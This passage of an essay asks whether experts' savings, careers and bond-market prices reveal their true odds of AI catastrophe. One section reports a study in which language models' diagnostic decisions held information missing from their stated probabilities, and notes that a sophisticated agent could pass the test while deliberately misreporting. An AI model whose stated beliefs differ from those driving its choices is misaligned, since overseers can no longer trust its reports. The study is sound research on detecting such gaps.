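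Expecting powerful AI can be a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that accept lower returns because wealth will have strategic value once such AI arrives. A person who fears both extinction and poverty in an automated economy might save as much as someone who fears neither.

Borrowing to enjoy the last years also makes little sense for someone who thinks they can help prevent the disaster. *You can't really bet on doom* argues that people who see some chance of stopping AI should spend much of their time and money trying to stop it, and that many of the most visible pessimists do.

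### Careers

Time spent working on a problem is harder to fake than a stated number, but a person's career doesn't reveal their probability either. Coxon and Hubinger agree that AI could kill everyone, yet one left Anthropic and the other stayed to work on alignment. Changing careers to help prevent extinction could seem worthwhile to someone who puts the risk at 5%, or even 1%, so the worried expert's job fits both the private belief and the public number.

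The choice of a job is better evidence against very low numbers. If an expert puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% but gives up a well-paid post to work on preventing it, a questioner has good reason to ask why. The expert may have moved because of worry about lesser harms.

### What interest rates can tell us

If enough people expected extinction or enormous wealth, their combined choices should show up in financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either expectation would raise long-term real interest rates. People who expect to be dead have no use for savings, and people who expect to be rich don't need them. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer more. The argument rests on the Ramsey rule:

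r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate; ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it; g is expected growth; and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a sudden rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In the earlier essay that the paper builds on, Chow and colleagues note that the US 30-year real interest rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They conclude that either investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly wrong and people who know better could profit.

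Chow and colleagues also cite evidence that beliefs about dying change behaviour. In Malawi, a new life-extending AIDS treatment led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These risks are to individuals and are often large. A few Cold War studies found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but Chow and colleagues consider that evidence severely limited.

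The yearly chance of extinction from AI adds directly to ρ. Spread evenly from now to 2100, a 5% risk adds about 0.07 percentage points to the real rate, and a 20% risk adds about 0.3. The difference, about a quarter of a point, would be impossible to detect among everything else that moves interest rates. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin said that long-term real rates had risen by two to three points over about four years, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. Even odds of extinction within ten years would add about seven points, so low rates are fair evidence that most investors don't share Soares's view, but they aren't evidence against a 20% risk by 2100.

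Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI leads to new and much better goods, a dollar may be worth more to people later than now, and they might save more. This answers the half of the argument about growth, but not the half about extinction. Halperin accepts that markets are worse at pricing distant events, because a trader who is right may have to wait many years to be paid. A trader who is right about extinction gets paid only if other investors become frightened beforehand.

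Recent data are hard to reconcile with the simple theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under a simple model, the falls imply that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

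If the second reading were the full explanation, 30 releases would have removed nearly three percentage points from the yearly chance, so investors would have had to start out remarkably worried or hopeful. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. For example, AI may enrich people who save a lot and want safe assets, which would push yields down.

The earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), identifies a deeper difficulty, which is that bond yields can't distinguish "doom", when everyone is dead, from "bliss", when nobody lacks anything. Investments become irrelevant after either one, so both have the same effect on prices in the model. An unused retirement account is ambiguous in the same way, since it fits both Soares's reasons and Musk's. A market rate also combines the beliefs of millions of investors. It might make us doubt that 20% is right,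 but it doesn't show whether a particular expert believes it.

### Do the choices add anything to the number?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a formal test of whether stated probabilities are the beliefs behind choices. They designed it for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The idea is that a stated probability, if sincere, should already contain everything the speaker knows that bears on the choice. Once we know the probability, the choice should tell us nothing more about what will happen:

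P(event, given the stated probability and the choice) = P(event, given the stated probability)

A hypothetical expert who fails the test says 20% for each of 200 resolvable questions and can buy insurance against each event. They decline it on 100 questions, and five of those events happen. They buy it on the other 100, and 35 happen. The expert evidently knew which events were more likely, but the flat 20% didn't reflect that.

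Yamin and colleagues gave four versions of language models descriptions of patients from four medical datasets. In one conversation they asked for the probability of a disease, and in a separate one they asked the model to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the decisions contained some information about the true diagnosis that was missing from the stated probabilities. Predicting the diagnosis from both the probability and the decision, rather than the probability alone, reduced the average squared error by about 15% for Meta's Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 at its high-reasoning setting.

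The second part of the test checks whether choices shift consistently as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly didn't in one. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both parts is indistinguishable, on those cases, from some roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated numbers.

An expert can still pass this test with inflated numbers. Suppose an expert's real beliefs about various events are 2%, 5% or 10%, and they always state four times as much. Each stated number corresponds to exactly one belief, so the choices add no information, and they still shift in the right direction. The test makes no assumption about how much the expert minds each outcome, so someone who buys insurance at a stated 20% could be a sincere person who isn't very cautious. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated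 agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. To catch a constant exaggeration, the questioner needs choices with known odds, such as bets on the spinner. An expert who says 20% but prefers a 10% spinner has contradicted the stated number, however cautious they are, unless they dislike unknown chances.

Applying the test to people would take a lot of work. An expert would have to give probabilities for many events whose outcomes become known, and make a real choice about each one. A language model can give the probability and make the choice in separate conversations, without remembering the first, but a person may adjust the choice to match the number. To limit this, the questioner could leave several weeks between the two, mix in other questions and keep the choices private. The stakes would also have to be similar across questions, or a choice might reflect how much the expert cares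 about an event instead of how likely they think it is.

The number of questions is the hardest requirement to meet. If the expert in the insurance example had answered only 40, we would expect about one event among the 20 uninsured questions and seven among the 20 insured ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, and few experts would show so large a gap among questions they had given the same probability. Pooling answers from a whole camp would give more data but could make honest people fail. If the camp's more cautious members also underestimate risks, the events they insure against will happen more often than the events their colleagues leave uninsured, even when everyone has stated what they believe. The test therefore has to compare answers from a single expert, who would need to answer a few hundred questions.
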